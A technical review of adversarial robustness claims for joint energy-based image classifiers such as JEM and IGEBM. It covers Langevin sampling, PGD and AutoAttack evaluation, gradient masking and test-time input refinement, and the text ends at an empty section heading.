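# Adversarial robustness claims for joint energy-based classifiers

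## How a classifier can also be an energy-based model, and how robustness is measured

A joint energy-based classifier is a neural network that uses the same outputs to classify an input and to score how likely that input is to occur. It is trained both to predict labels and to assign high likelihood to the training inputs. The best-known example is the Joint Energy-based Model (JEM), which Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*.

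A well-known weakness of image classifiers is that changes no person would notice can make them put a picture in the wrong class, and someone who knows the network can compute such changes. The standard remedy is adversarial training (AT), which attacks the training images during training and teaches the classifier the right labels for the attacked versions. Grathwohl and colleagues reported that JEM withstood attacks considerably better than an ordinary classifier, although its training had included no attacked images. It did better still when they first moved each input a few steps towards something the model scored as more likely. If that is right, modelling the data gives a classifier some robustness without AT. Judging the claim requires attention to what the likelihood score measures and how hard the testers attacked.

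### One set of logits, three probabilities

A classifier with K classes takes an input x, for instance an image written as a long list of pixel values, and returns K real numbers f(x)[1], …, f(x)[K], the logits. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)[y])}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)[y'])}$$

The class with the largest logit is the prediction. Nothing here depends on whether x is a common sort of image or pure static.

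An energy-based model (EBM) is about exactly that. It gives each input one number, the energy E(x), and lower energy means higher probability:

$$p(x)=\frac{\exp(-E(x))}{Z},\qquad Z=\int \exp(-E(x))\,dx$$

The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Almost any function that returns a number can serve as the energy, so researchers can reuse whatever network architecture works well, but this freedom makes Z hard to compute. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so Z is an integral over 3,072 dimensions, which nobody can compute. Researchers can still compute how much more likely one image is than another, because Z cancels out of the ratio.

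Grathwohl and colleagues noticed that the logits of any classifier already define such a model. Take the negative logit of class y as the joint energy of the input and the label, E(x,y) = −f(x)[y]. Then

$$p(x,y)=\frac{\exp(f(x)[y])}{Z}$$

where Z now sums over labels as well as integrating over inputs. Adding up over the classes removes the label and leaves a density over inputs alone:

$$p(x)=\frac{\sum_{y}\exp(f(x)[y])}{Z},\qquad E(x)=-\log\sum_{y}\exp(f(x)[y])$$

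This E(x) is the marginal energy. Dividing p(x,y) by p(x) gives p(y|x), and since both have the same denominator Z, it cancels and leaves the ordinary softmax. The network can therefore compute class probabilities exactly, even though the Z required to compute p(x) is unknown.

Suppose a three-class network returns the logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 58.32. The softmax gives class 1 a probability of about 0.94, and the marginal energy is −log 58.32, or about −4.07. Adding 10 to every logit multiplies each exponential, and so their sum, by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The class probabilities don't change, but the energy falls to about −14.07. The model would give an image with logits (14, 11, 10) the same class probabilities as one with logits (4, 1, 0), but a density about 22,000 times as high.

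Ordinary training leaves this extra freedom alone. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, minus the log of the probability that the softmax gives the correct class. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, wrote that loss in terms of the two energies:

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=-f(x)[y]+\log\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)[y'])=E(x,y)-E(x)$$

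In the example, the loss is −4 + 4.07 = 0.07 if class 1 is correct and −1 + 4.07 = 3.07 if class 2 is correct. Adding 10 to every logit shifts both energies equally, so the loss doesn't change. A standard classifier therefore has a marginal energy, but its training doesn't push that energy to be low on real photographs and high on static. Joint training does, by also rewarding the network for a high log p(x) on the training images.

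Because of the same cancellation, adding any function g(x) to all of a classifier's logits leaves every prediction unchanged, even on attacked inputs, but can turn E(x) into any function. A good density therefore doesn't make a classifier robust by itself. If joint training makes a network that classifies unmodified inputs more robust, it must do so through the weights that the two tasks share, by changing the differences between logits. E(x) becomes part of the classifier when the system uses refinement, which takes a few steps down the energy from each input before classifying it. An attack then has to succeed despite those steps.

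### The likelihood gradient and Langevin sampling

To train on likelihood, one adjusts the network's weights θ so that log p(x) rises on the training images. Since log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, and Z depends on the weights, the intractable constant seems to get in the way again. Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, give the standard way round it. Differentiating log Z brings down a factor of −∇E inside the integral, weighted by exp(−E)/Z, and that weight is the model's own density:

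$$\nabla_\theta \log Z=\int \frac{\exp(-E(x'))}{Z}\,\bigl(-\nabla_\theta E(x')\bigr)\,dx'=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\bigl[-\nabla_\theta E(x')\bigr]$$

Putting this back gives the likelihood gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \log p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\bigl[\nabla_\theta E(x')\bigr]-\nabla_\theta E(x)$$

A step along this gradient lowers the energy of a real image and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes the second effect as raising the energy of states to which the model currently gives high probability. If training only lowered the energy of real images, the network could lower the energy everywhere by adding a constant to all its logits, without learning anything about images. Raising the energy of the samples cancels the effect of that constant. The two effects of the step balance on average once the samples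 match the data in the respects that the network can detect.

The formula no longer needs Z, but it does need samples, and the usual source is Langevin sampling. Z doesn't depend on x, so the slope of log p(x) with respect to the input is just −∇E(x), which a network can compute by backpropagation. Starting from some image x₀, one repeats

$$x_{i+1}=x_i-\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\nabla_x E(x_i)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\alpha)$$

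that is, a small step down the energy plus random noise whose variance equals the step size α. Papers on joint models mostly call this SGLD, for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Without the noise, every chain of steps would slide into the nearest dip and stop. The noise is what spreads the chains out in proportion to probability. As the steps shrink to zero and their number goes to infinity, the end points follow p(x) exactly, under regularity conditions that Song and Kingma mention.

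For a joint classifier, differentiating the marginal energy gives the downhill direction −∇ₓE(x) = Σ p(y|x) ∇ₓf(x)[y], so each step follows the logit gradients, weighted by the class probabilities at that point. If an attack has raised the wrong class's probability to 0.94, the first step mainly raises the wrong logit. Refinement can still correct such an input, since later steps may turn back toward the right class as the probabilities change, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

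In practice, nobody runs chains long enough to get near the limit. One Langevin step takes about as much computation as one training iteration of an ordinary classifier, so the number of steps per update, K, stays small; it was 20 for JEM. To get better samples from short chains, some researchers start them at training images, a method called contrastive divergence. Others continue them from stored samples of earlier updates. With either method, Song and Kingma warn, chains that stop early can bias the gradient and leave a model that doesn't capture the data faithfully.

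The second shortcut is to add less noise than the formula prescribes. Grathwohl and colleagues explain that when the steps are large enough to make progress, noise of the prescribed size overwhelms the gradient. They set α to 2 and used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on images with pixel values from −1 to 1. The formula would require a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, which is some 140 times as large. They acknowledge that this is no longer valid Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the family of methods that includes Langevin sampling. With so little noise, it is close to plain gradient descent.

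Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, kept running the chains of trained networks to see where they ended. Short chains produced realistic images, but long ones produced garish, oversaturated images with much lower energy than any real photograph. This held for the earlier image models they examined. Because the learned energy was lowest for unrealistic images, they concluded that one should not describe such a network as an approximate density of its training data. They did train networks without this defect, but it took carefully tuned noise and 500 steps per update with chains carried over between updates, or around 20,000 steps with chains that started from noise each time.

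In the companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues call the short chain "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" but defend its use. The fixed K-step procedure generates good images even though the energy behind it is not a proper density, so they keep the procedure and discard the energy. Short chains remain common. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) also tunes step size and noise separately and describes the result as "an efficient but biased sampler".

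JEM uses 20 sampling steps and faint noise, so its E(x) can't be read as a log-probability. I would be surprised if real photographs had the lowest energies.

Its energy is more plausibly a learned score that short sampling chains can lower when they start from points like those used in training. Lowering that score may be enough to move an attacked image back towards its class, but this interpretation weakens the argument that low energy marks the region where real images lie.

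### Attacks, and what makes them fail

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a machine learning system err. For image classifiers, this usually means an altered image x′ that the network misclassifies and that lies within a distance ε of the original x. The two most common distances are the L-infinity and L2 norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and its usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it across many. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74, well beyond the limit of 0.5 used to train one of the L2 models that Grathwohl and colleagues compared with JEM. Robustness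 figures under the two norms are therefore not interchangeable.

Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but they argue that the limits are well defined and that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

A white-box attacker knows the network, its weights and any defence around it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, or knows even less. Tests usually assume a white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret. If a defence generates new random numbers for each input, the white-box attacker may not know the numbers but does know their distribution. Carlini and colleagues also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence, because a standard attack with default settings may fail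 for reasons unrelated to robustness.

The workhorse among white-box attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the L-infinity version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\bigl(x^{t}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\bigr)$$

where L is the loss on the correct label y, η is the step size, and Π moves the result back inside the permitted distance whenever a step overshoots. PGD-20 takes 20 such steps. Testers often restart from several random points near the original image and count the attack as successful if any run works.

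Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss as weaknesses. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change this loss, as the worked example showed, but multiplying them by one does. Large logits push the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. In one CIFAR-10 model, this happened to nearly every entry of the gradient, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, gave a much more accurate measure of the model's robustness. The same paper introduced AutoAttack (AA), a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune, which has become a standard robustness test.

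That vanishing gradient is a case of gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples that exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. The causes it lists include randomness at test time and long chains of repeated network evaluations, through which gradients can explode or vanish. Langevin refinement has both, so any test of its robustness has to rule out gradient masking.

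Some signs of a faulty robustness test are easy to check. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and a gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient-based one. With no limit on how much an image can be changed, any attack should succeed on every image. If randomly sampling points near an image finds errors that PGD misses, PGD is not working properly.

Against randomness, Athalye and colleagues use expectation over transformation (EOT). Write t for one random run of the defence, T for the distribution of such runs and f for the classifier. A single run gives a noisy gradient that may point the wrong way, so the attacker averages over several:

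$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x))=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x))$$

The attack then targets the defence's typical behaviour. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking the attack by fixing the random numbers and running it again. If it still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty.

Adversarial training came through the same scrutiny well. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

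$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)\Bigr]$$

The inner part searches for the change δ that raises the loss most, which PGD does approximately, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting image. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues tested the method with δ limited to 0.031, measured 47% accuracy and found no sign of masked gradients. Adversarial training is therefore the natural baseline for JEM.

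Energy-based training and adversarial training both use gradients to change inputs and then update the weights on the result, but they change the energy in opposite directions. In energy-based training, Langevin steps lower the energy of the inputs, and the weight update then raises the energy at the end points. Only adversarial training searches directly for errors near the original inputs, using PGD to increase the loss. Zhu and colleagues found that the attacked images have higher joint energy, which training then lowers.

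### One number or a curve

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a named attack at a given perturbation size. For example, "50% at 8/255 under PGD-20" means that the model classifies half the test images correctly when the PGD-20 attack perturbs them by up to 8/255. Clean accuracy, measured with no attack, should be reported too because it limits how high robust accuracy can be.

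The other approach asks, image by image, how small a change suffices. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write δ*(x) for the smallest successful change to x and define the robustness–perturbation curve over a test set D as

$$\rho^{*}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{I}\bigl[\|\delta^{*}(x)\|_p>\varepsilon\bigr]$$

where the indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Reading the curve at a single ε returns the robust accuracy there. Some attacks minimise the size of the change directly. A fixed-size attack like PGD can do the job through binary search, with a smaller limit after each success and a larger one after each failure.

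The average smallest successful change and the accuracy at a fixed limit can rank two models differently. Suppose the smallest successful changes to four test images are 2, 5, 9 and 20 for model A and 7, 7, 7 and 30 for model B, in units of 1/255. The median is 7 for both, and B has the higher mean, 12.75 against 9. At a limit of 4/255, B still classifies all four images correctly and A classifies three. At 8/255, A classifies two correctly and B only one. At 25/255, B is ahead again.

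The ranking of real models also changes with perturbation size. When Scionis and colleagues varied the perturbation size in AutoAttack's L2 ranking for CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) had recommended full curves as the standard tool for this reason. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that attacks are hard to compare because success rates at a fixed size and median perturbation sizes are incompatible criteria. It adds that the area under a curve also depends on clean accuracy.

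Both kinds of report can overstate robustness but not understate it. If an attack succeeds at some distance, the smallest successful change is no larger than that distance, but a failed attack does not prove that no successful change exists. Measured robustness is therefore an upper limit on true robustness, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Grathwohl and colleagues obtained their published curves for JEM by running PGD with binary search on 300 test images. To compare those curves with a later figure at 8/255, one has to read the relevant curve at that point and check whether the two attacks were equally strong.

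## 2019: joint training and the first robustness results without input refinement

Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM to give high joint probability to the training images together with their labels. The quantity to maximise is log p(x,y), which one can split up in more than one way. They chose

$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(x)+\log p(y\mid x)$$

because the network can compute the second term exactly, so ordinary cross-entropy training takes care of it. Only the first term needs Langevin samples, and short chains bias its gradient. The split was meant to keep that bias out of the class probabilities.

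Earlier work, including Du and Mordatch's IGEBM, had used log p(x|y) + log p(y) instead, with a separate density for each class. Each density has its own unknown constant, so the logits of different classes can't be compared. Adding 5 to the "truck" logit for every image leaves p(x|truck) unchanged, because the constant grows by the same factor, but the network would now label many more images as trucks. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM with this split, it classified 30.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 92.9% with their own split and 10% for guessing. The generated images were also worse, with an FID (an image quality score where lower is better) of 61.8 against 38.4.

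The two energies show where the difference comes from. Write x̂ for an image at the end of a Langevin chain. Training minimises the cross-entropy plus E(x) − E(x̂), and since the cross-entropy equals E(x,y) − E(x), the marginal energy of the real image drops out:

$$L=\underbrace{E(x,y)-E(x)}_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\underbrace{E(x)-E(\hat x)}_{\text{likelihood}}=E(x,y)-E(\hat x)$$

On the real image, the combined loss directly affects only the correct logit, which it raises. Cross-entropy alone would also lower the wrong logits, but the likelihood term raises them by the same amount. Only the E(x̂) term restrains the wrong logits, by lowering the logits of generated images, the largest most of all. The classifier therefore depends on sample quality more than the argument about bias suggests, because one term has an unbiased gradient but the training as a whole does not. With the other split,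 the loss is E(x,y) − E(x̂,y) for a sample x̂ of the same class, and no term compares one class with another.

(The pseudocode in the paper has the likelihood term with its sign reversed, which would teach the network that real images are unlikely. The paper's gradient formula gives the version above.)

### One training update

Each update of the weights goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of labelled images, scale the pixel values to between −1 and 1, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, or about 4/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. Compute the cross-entropy.
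2. Choose starting points for the Langevin chains. With 95% probability a chain starts from a replay buffer, a store of 10,000 images that earlier updates generated. Otherwise it starts from uniform random noise.
3. Run 20 Langevin steps down the marginal energy, with the large step size and faint noise described earlier.
4. Add E(x) − E(x̂) to the cross-entropy and adjust the weights to lower the sum.
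5. Put the finished images into the buffer.

The buffer saves computation. When Grathwohl and colleagues started every chain afresh, they needed at least 80 steps per update to train stably, compared with 20 with the buffer. If each finished image replaces the one it started from, a 5% restart rate lets a chain run for 20 updates on average, or 400 steps. Oddly, this led young chains to produce nearly all frogs and old ones nearly all cars, which the researchers attributed to a probable defect of the buffer method. They also tried choosing a class first and using only its logit to guide the chain, which made better-looking images but cut accuracy to 91.2%.

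The network was a WideResNet-28-10, a standard image classifier with 28 layers, ten times as wide as the basic design. Grathwohl and colleagues removed its batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using averages over the current batch, so that the output would depend only on the input image. Removing it raised the error on CIFAR-10 from 4.2% to 6.4%, and they later found that they could have kept it. JEM's error was 7.1%, so joint training added only another 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, JEM reached 72.2% accuracy, against 74.2% for the same architecture without energy training. It lost no accuracy on SVHN's house-number images. Training took about 36 hours on one graphics processor and regularly diverged, so they had to restart it.

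These accuracies matter for the robustness claim because IGEBM had already shown some resistance to attacks but classified only 49.1% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. JEM was the first model of this kind accurate enough that one might use it as a classifier.

### Why joint training might make a classifier robust

Grathwohl and colleagues give several reasons to expect robustness, all of them analogies with adversarial training (AT). In the closest analogy, the training loop has the same min-max form as AT. Leaving the noise aside, Langevin steps adjust x̂ to maximize the likelihood loss E(x) − E(x̂), and the weight update then reduces it. Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, a later version of JEM, conclude from this similarity that energy-based models should be more robust than standard classifiers.

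I don't think the form alone supports that conclusion, because only adversarial training searches for errors near labelled images. JEM's chains start from noise or a stored sample, can move any distance, and don't use labels.

The 2019 paper also notes that adversarially trained classifiers can generate convincing images through repeated gradient steps, much like Langevin sampling. Robust training can therefore produce something like a generative model, but it doesn't follow that generative training produces robustness, which JEM's robustness claim depends on.

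The remaining argument is more mathematical and goes through gradients. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how much damage a small attack can do. If the attack may change x by at most ε in the Lp norm, then to first order

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\bigl|L(x+\delta,y)-L(x,y)\bigr|\approx\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

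For an L-infinity attack, q is 1, so the attack raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. If all 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image have size 0.01, an attack of 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.96. The effects of same-sized changes with random signs would mostly cancel, typically moving the loss by about 0.017. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the formula to prove that, for small ε, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images amounts to adding a penalty of ε/2 times this gradient norm.

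Score matching, another way to train energy-based models, also contains a gradient penalty. It fits the slope of log p(x) rather than log p(x) itself, so it never needs the constant Z. Up to a constant, it minimises

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\Bigl[\tfrac12\|\nabla_x\log p(x)\|_2^2+\operatorname{tr}\bigl(\nabla_x^2\log p(x)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where the second term, the trace of the Hessian, measures how log p(x) curves around each training image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, applied this to classifiers, where the gradient of log p(x|y) is simply the gradient of the logit for class y.

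However, the two penalties act on different functions. AT flattens the classification loss, whose gradient is ∇E(x,y) − ∇E(x), while score matching flattens the log-density. As Srinivas and Fleuret point out, a shift common to all the logits changes the log-density but not the loss, so a network could have a flat log-density at every training image and still be easy to attack. The curvature term may even make the density less smooth, since it favors a density that peaks at the training images. In Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments, this term diverged towards minus infinity as the density approached an infinitely narrow spike at each image, until they added a penalty to limit it.

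JEM uses Langevin samples rather than score matching. Srinivas and Fleuret only conjecture a link between score matching and adversarial training, and they cite JEM's reported robustness as part of the evidence, so their paper can't count as independent support. Grathwohl and colleagues tested whether the finished model withstood attacks, but they didn't test any of these mechanisms, for instance by comparing the size of JEM's loss gradients with a standard classifier's.

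### The attacks

JEM-0 is the trained network used as a plain classifier. JEM-1 and JEM-10, also tested in the paper, refine each input before classifying it. JEM-0 is simpler to attack because it has no randomness at test time and no chain of sampling steps for the gradient to pass through, so two common causes of gradient masking are absent.

The main attack was white-box PGD from the Foolbox attack library, with 40 iterations and 20 random restarts, under both the L-infinity and the L2 norm. Binary search found the smallest successful perturbation for each image. With this search, the perturbation limit that the user enters is only a starting value, which the program adjusts in 20 steps by default, according to the Foolbox documentation page *Gradient-based attacks*. If every search step used all the restarts, one image could take 40 × 20 × 20 = 16,000 gradient computations. Grathwohl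 and colleagues say they attacked only 300 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, the same 300 for every model, because the attacks required so much computation.

Grathwohl et al. also ran two attacks that use no gradients. The boundary attack starts from an image that the network already puts in another class and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The pointwise attack is a brute-force search. Random starting points often failed for JEM in the boundary attack, so they started from a real image of a class that the network ranked among its top two for the original. PGD did better than both attacks, as one would hope if its gradients were useful, but this doesn't rule out a stronger gradient attack. PGD's fixed step size and its trouble with large logits, which Croce and Hein described the following year, could still have made any of the models look more robust than it was.

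With 300 images, a robust accuracy of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 2.9 points, so its 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. At 10% accuracy, the interval extends 3.4 points either way. Using the full test set of 10,000 images would have reduced the 6 points to 1.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than this, because all the models were tested on the same images. Suppose one model withstands the attack on 50% of the images and another on 45%, with 10% that only the first gets right and 5% that only the second does. The interval around the 5-point gap is then about ±4.3 points, compared with ±8 points if each model had been tested on its own random 300 images. So a large gap between two curves can be trusted, but a gap of a few points may be chance. These intervals don't account for variation between training runs.

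### JEM-0 between a standard classifier and adversarial training

JEM-0, which uses no input refinement, was noticeably more robust under PGD in both norms than a baseline network with standard classifier training. The ranking was the same under gradient-free attacks. Grathwohl and colleagues describe JEM overall as competitive with adversarial training (AT) but slightly less robust, and they credit refinement with raising it to that level. JEM-0 was less robust than AT at many perturbation sizes.

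It is hard to say how far below, because the paper has curves but no table of values, and I wouldn't trust a figure for JEM-0 at 8/255 estimated from a plot. "More robust than a standard classifier" is also a weak claim at that perturbation size. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier kept 55.6% accuracy at 1/255 under the strongest PGD setting, 22.9% at 2/255 and 8.6% at 3/255. That paper's new attack cut the last figure to 5.4%. Accuracy can only fall further at larger limits, so at 8/255 this network would classify at most about one image in twenty correctly. JEM-0 would be clearly better than that at either 10% or 40%, while Mądry's adversarially trained network managed 46%.

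Yang and Ji later ran Foolbox's PGD again and found the same order, with the standard classifier lowest, JEM and JEM++ close together above it, and AT highest. This makes it less likely that the 2019 result was due to chance in a sample of 300 images. It provides little evidence about robustness to stronger attacks, because they used the same kind of attack.

Both papers object that the comparison favours AT. Yang and Ji point out that the AT models had been trained on the kind of attack used in the test, while JEM had not. Grathwohl and colleagues add that each AT baseline had been trained for the norm used against it, whereas they attacked the same JEM under both norms. They cite Mądry and colleagues for the finding that a network trained against L-infinity attacks is considerably less robust to L2 attacks.

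An L2 limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit of 8/255, so protection against one kind of attack may not extend to the other. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect might reasonably prefer a model that does fairly well against both.

But AT does carry over to other norms to some extent. Mądry and colleagues report that their L-infinity network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, kept quite good accuracy under L2 changes large enough that they might confuse a person. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that training for one norm seemed to help against others. Settling the matter for CIFAR-10 would require testing JEM-0 and an L-infinity-trained network against the same L2 attack, then JEM-0 and an L2-trained network against the same L-infinity attack. Grathwohl and colleagues compared JEM only with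 baselines trained for the norm used in the attack. Their argument may explain part of JEM's deficit, but they didn't show that JEM is more robust than an adversarially trained network when neither was trained for the attack's norm.

### Images optimised from noise

In their last test, Grathwohl and colleagues did not require the attacked image to be close to a real one. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) uses the name "distal adversarials" for images that a classifier labels with high confidence even though they look nothing like the training data and typically resemble noise. Grathwohl's team generated them by starting from noise and changing the image to increase p("car"|x) until it exceeded 0.9.

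With the standard classifier, the result still looked like unstructured noise. An adversarially trained (AT) network, trained against L2 attacks of size 0.5, gave images with some structure, but they were unrealistic. With JEM, recognisable features of cars appeared. The search maximised only the class probability and did not also minimise marginal energy. Shifting all the logits by the same amount leaves that probability unchanged, so joint training must have changed the differences between logits, at least along the paths this search took.

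Still, the test suits JEM unusually well. One chain in twenty starts from uniform noise during training, so JEM, unlike the other two networks, was trained in that region. Cars are also a favourable choice of class. They had the highest log p(x) of any class in JEM, all of the 100 generated images with the highest likelihood were cars, and chains that ran for a long time nearly always turned into cars. The paper shows images for only this class and reports no success rates.

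Grathwohl and colleagues conclude that JEM does not confidently classify nonsensical images, but a table in their appendix suggests otherwise for unoptimised noise. It reports the chance that a model gives a random CIFAR-10 photograph a higher maximum class probability than a random image of uniform noise. This was 0.97 for the standard classifier but 0.41 for JEM, so JEM gave the noise image the higher class probability more often than not. Since JEM is usually confident about real photographs, it must have been confident about much of the noise too. JEM's log p(x) separated the photographs from the noise perfectly, but JEM-0 does not use that score to classify.

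## 2019–2021: refining inputs with Langevin steps before classification

JEM-1 and JEM-10, unlike JEM-0, use the energy at test time. They run one and ten Langevin steps respectively from each test image, then classify the resulting image. Du and Mordatch (2019) had tried much the same thing earlier that year with a model called IGEBM, in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*. The main difficulty with this kind of defence, already present in their test, is that the steps meant to protect the classifier can also interfere with the attack used to measure the protection.

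### IGEBM and an attack that left refinement out

IGEBM classifies poorly because it models a separate density for each class. Du and Mordatch report 49.6% accuracy on unmodified CIFAR-10 images, and Grathwohl and colleagues list 49.1%. Each layer has a set of scaling factors and offsets for every class, and each pass through the network uses one class's set to compute a single energy rather than ten logits. Classifying an image therefore takes ten passes, and the class with the lowest energy is the prediction. Training uses 60-step Langevin chains, three times as long as JEM's.

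Du and Mordatch ran PGD-20 against the plain classifier, whose logits were the ten negative class energies. They then ran ten Langevin steps from each attacked image under each class's energy, kept every chain within 0.03 of that image, and chose the class with the lowest final energy. The attack did not account for these steps. IGEBM did better than Mądry's adversarially trained network under L-infinity attacks larger than 13, apparently in units of 1/255.

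Refinement can't explain much of the advantage over Mądry's network at that size. A limit of 0.03 is about 7.65/255. If it applies to each pixel value, as the attack's own limit does, the chains can almost reverse an attack of 8/255, but they leave a pixel value that was moved by 13/255 more than 5/255 from its original value. The advantage must come mostly from the trained energies or from a weakness in the attack.

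One of Du and Mordatch's results hinted at such a weakness. When they included the sampling steps in the attack, they found it "less successful than without". An attacker who knows about the refinement can always ignore it, so knowing more should never hurt. When the better-informed attack does worse, its gradients are probably pointing in the wrong direction.

### How refinement could undo an attack

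Grathwohl and colleagues observe that an attacked image may be close to a real one in pixel distance but still very unlikely under the model. If so, the classifier fails because its training data contained hardly anything like the attacked image. A few steps down the marginal energy should move the image to a nearby point that is likely under the model, "undoing" the attack. They were encouraged by a robust classifier for handwritten digits, which compares each input with images generated by a separate model for each class. That approach had not worked beyond digits, and they hoped JEM could extend it to photographs.

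JEM runs its chain on the marginal energy, so it doesn't need a separate chain for each class, and it sets no limit on how far the chain may move the image. The argument holds only if attacked images have higher energy than the originals, which later work examined, and if moving downhill in energy leads back to the right class.

In a toy example of these steps, an image is a single pixel value x with energy E(x) = x²/2, which is lowest at 0. A noiseless step of size 0.1 replaces x with x − 0.1x = 0.9x, so ten steps multiply it by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The clean image is at 1, and the classifier labels images correctly below 1.5 and incorrectly above it. An attack adds 0.8, moving the image to 1.8, where the classifier mislabels it. After ten steps, the attacked image is at 0.63 and the clean one at 0.35. The gap between them has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.28, and the classifier labels both correctly.

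But refinement has also moved the clean image. If the classifier had been right above 0.5 and wrong below it, refinement would have turned a correct prediction into an error without any attack. The steps shrink all distances inside the well, including those between images of different classes, so they can remove an attack and keep the content only if each class has its own well. In that case, an attacker can push the image just over the ridge between two wells, and refinement will carry it into the wrong one.

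In Croce and Hein's tests, refinement lowered JEM's accuracy on unmodified images from 92.82% to 92.31% with one step and 90.99% with ten. Refinement can also change which features decide the label. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) refined images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Their joint models then classified these images by shape more often, with no retraining.

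### What an attacker can do about it

An attacker who knows about the ten steps can plan for them. In the toy example, the classifier now goes wrong only if 0.35x exceeds 1.5, so the attacker has to raise x above 4.3, a change of 3.3 instead of 0.5. With a single pixel, the attacker can only make a larger change, so refinement has made the classifier more robust even against this attacker.

With 3,072 pixel values, the attacker can also pick a better direction. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the energy, which describes how it curves in each direction, and suppose that it stays roughly constant along the chain. Ten noiseless steps of size 0.1 then turn a change δ into

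$$\delta_{10}=(I-0.1H)^{10}\,\delta$$

After ten steps, 35% of the change remains along a direction with curvature 1, as before, and 90% remains along one with curvature 0.1. If the energy curves downward, with curvature −1, the change grows to 2.6 times its original size. Differentiating the loss through all ten steps multiplies its gradient by the same matrix, so the attack shifts toward directions that refinement barely shrinks or even amplifies.

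The same formula shows how this attack can fail. Along a direction with curvature 10, the factor is zero, so the gradient vanishes. With curvature 30, each step multiplies the gradient by −2, so it grows about a thousandfold after ten steps. In a real network the curvature also changes from point to point, so a gradient dominated by such directions may be a poor guide to the effect of a realistically sized step. A gradient attack may therefore miss nearby adversarial images that fool the refined classifier.

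### The 2019 attack on JEM-1 and JEM-10

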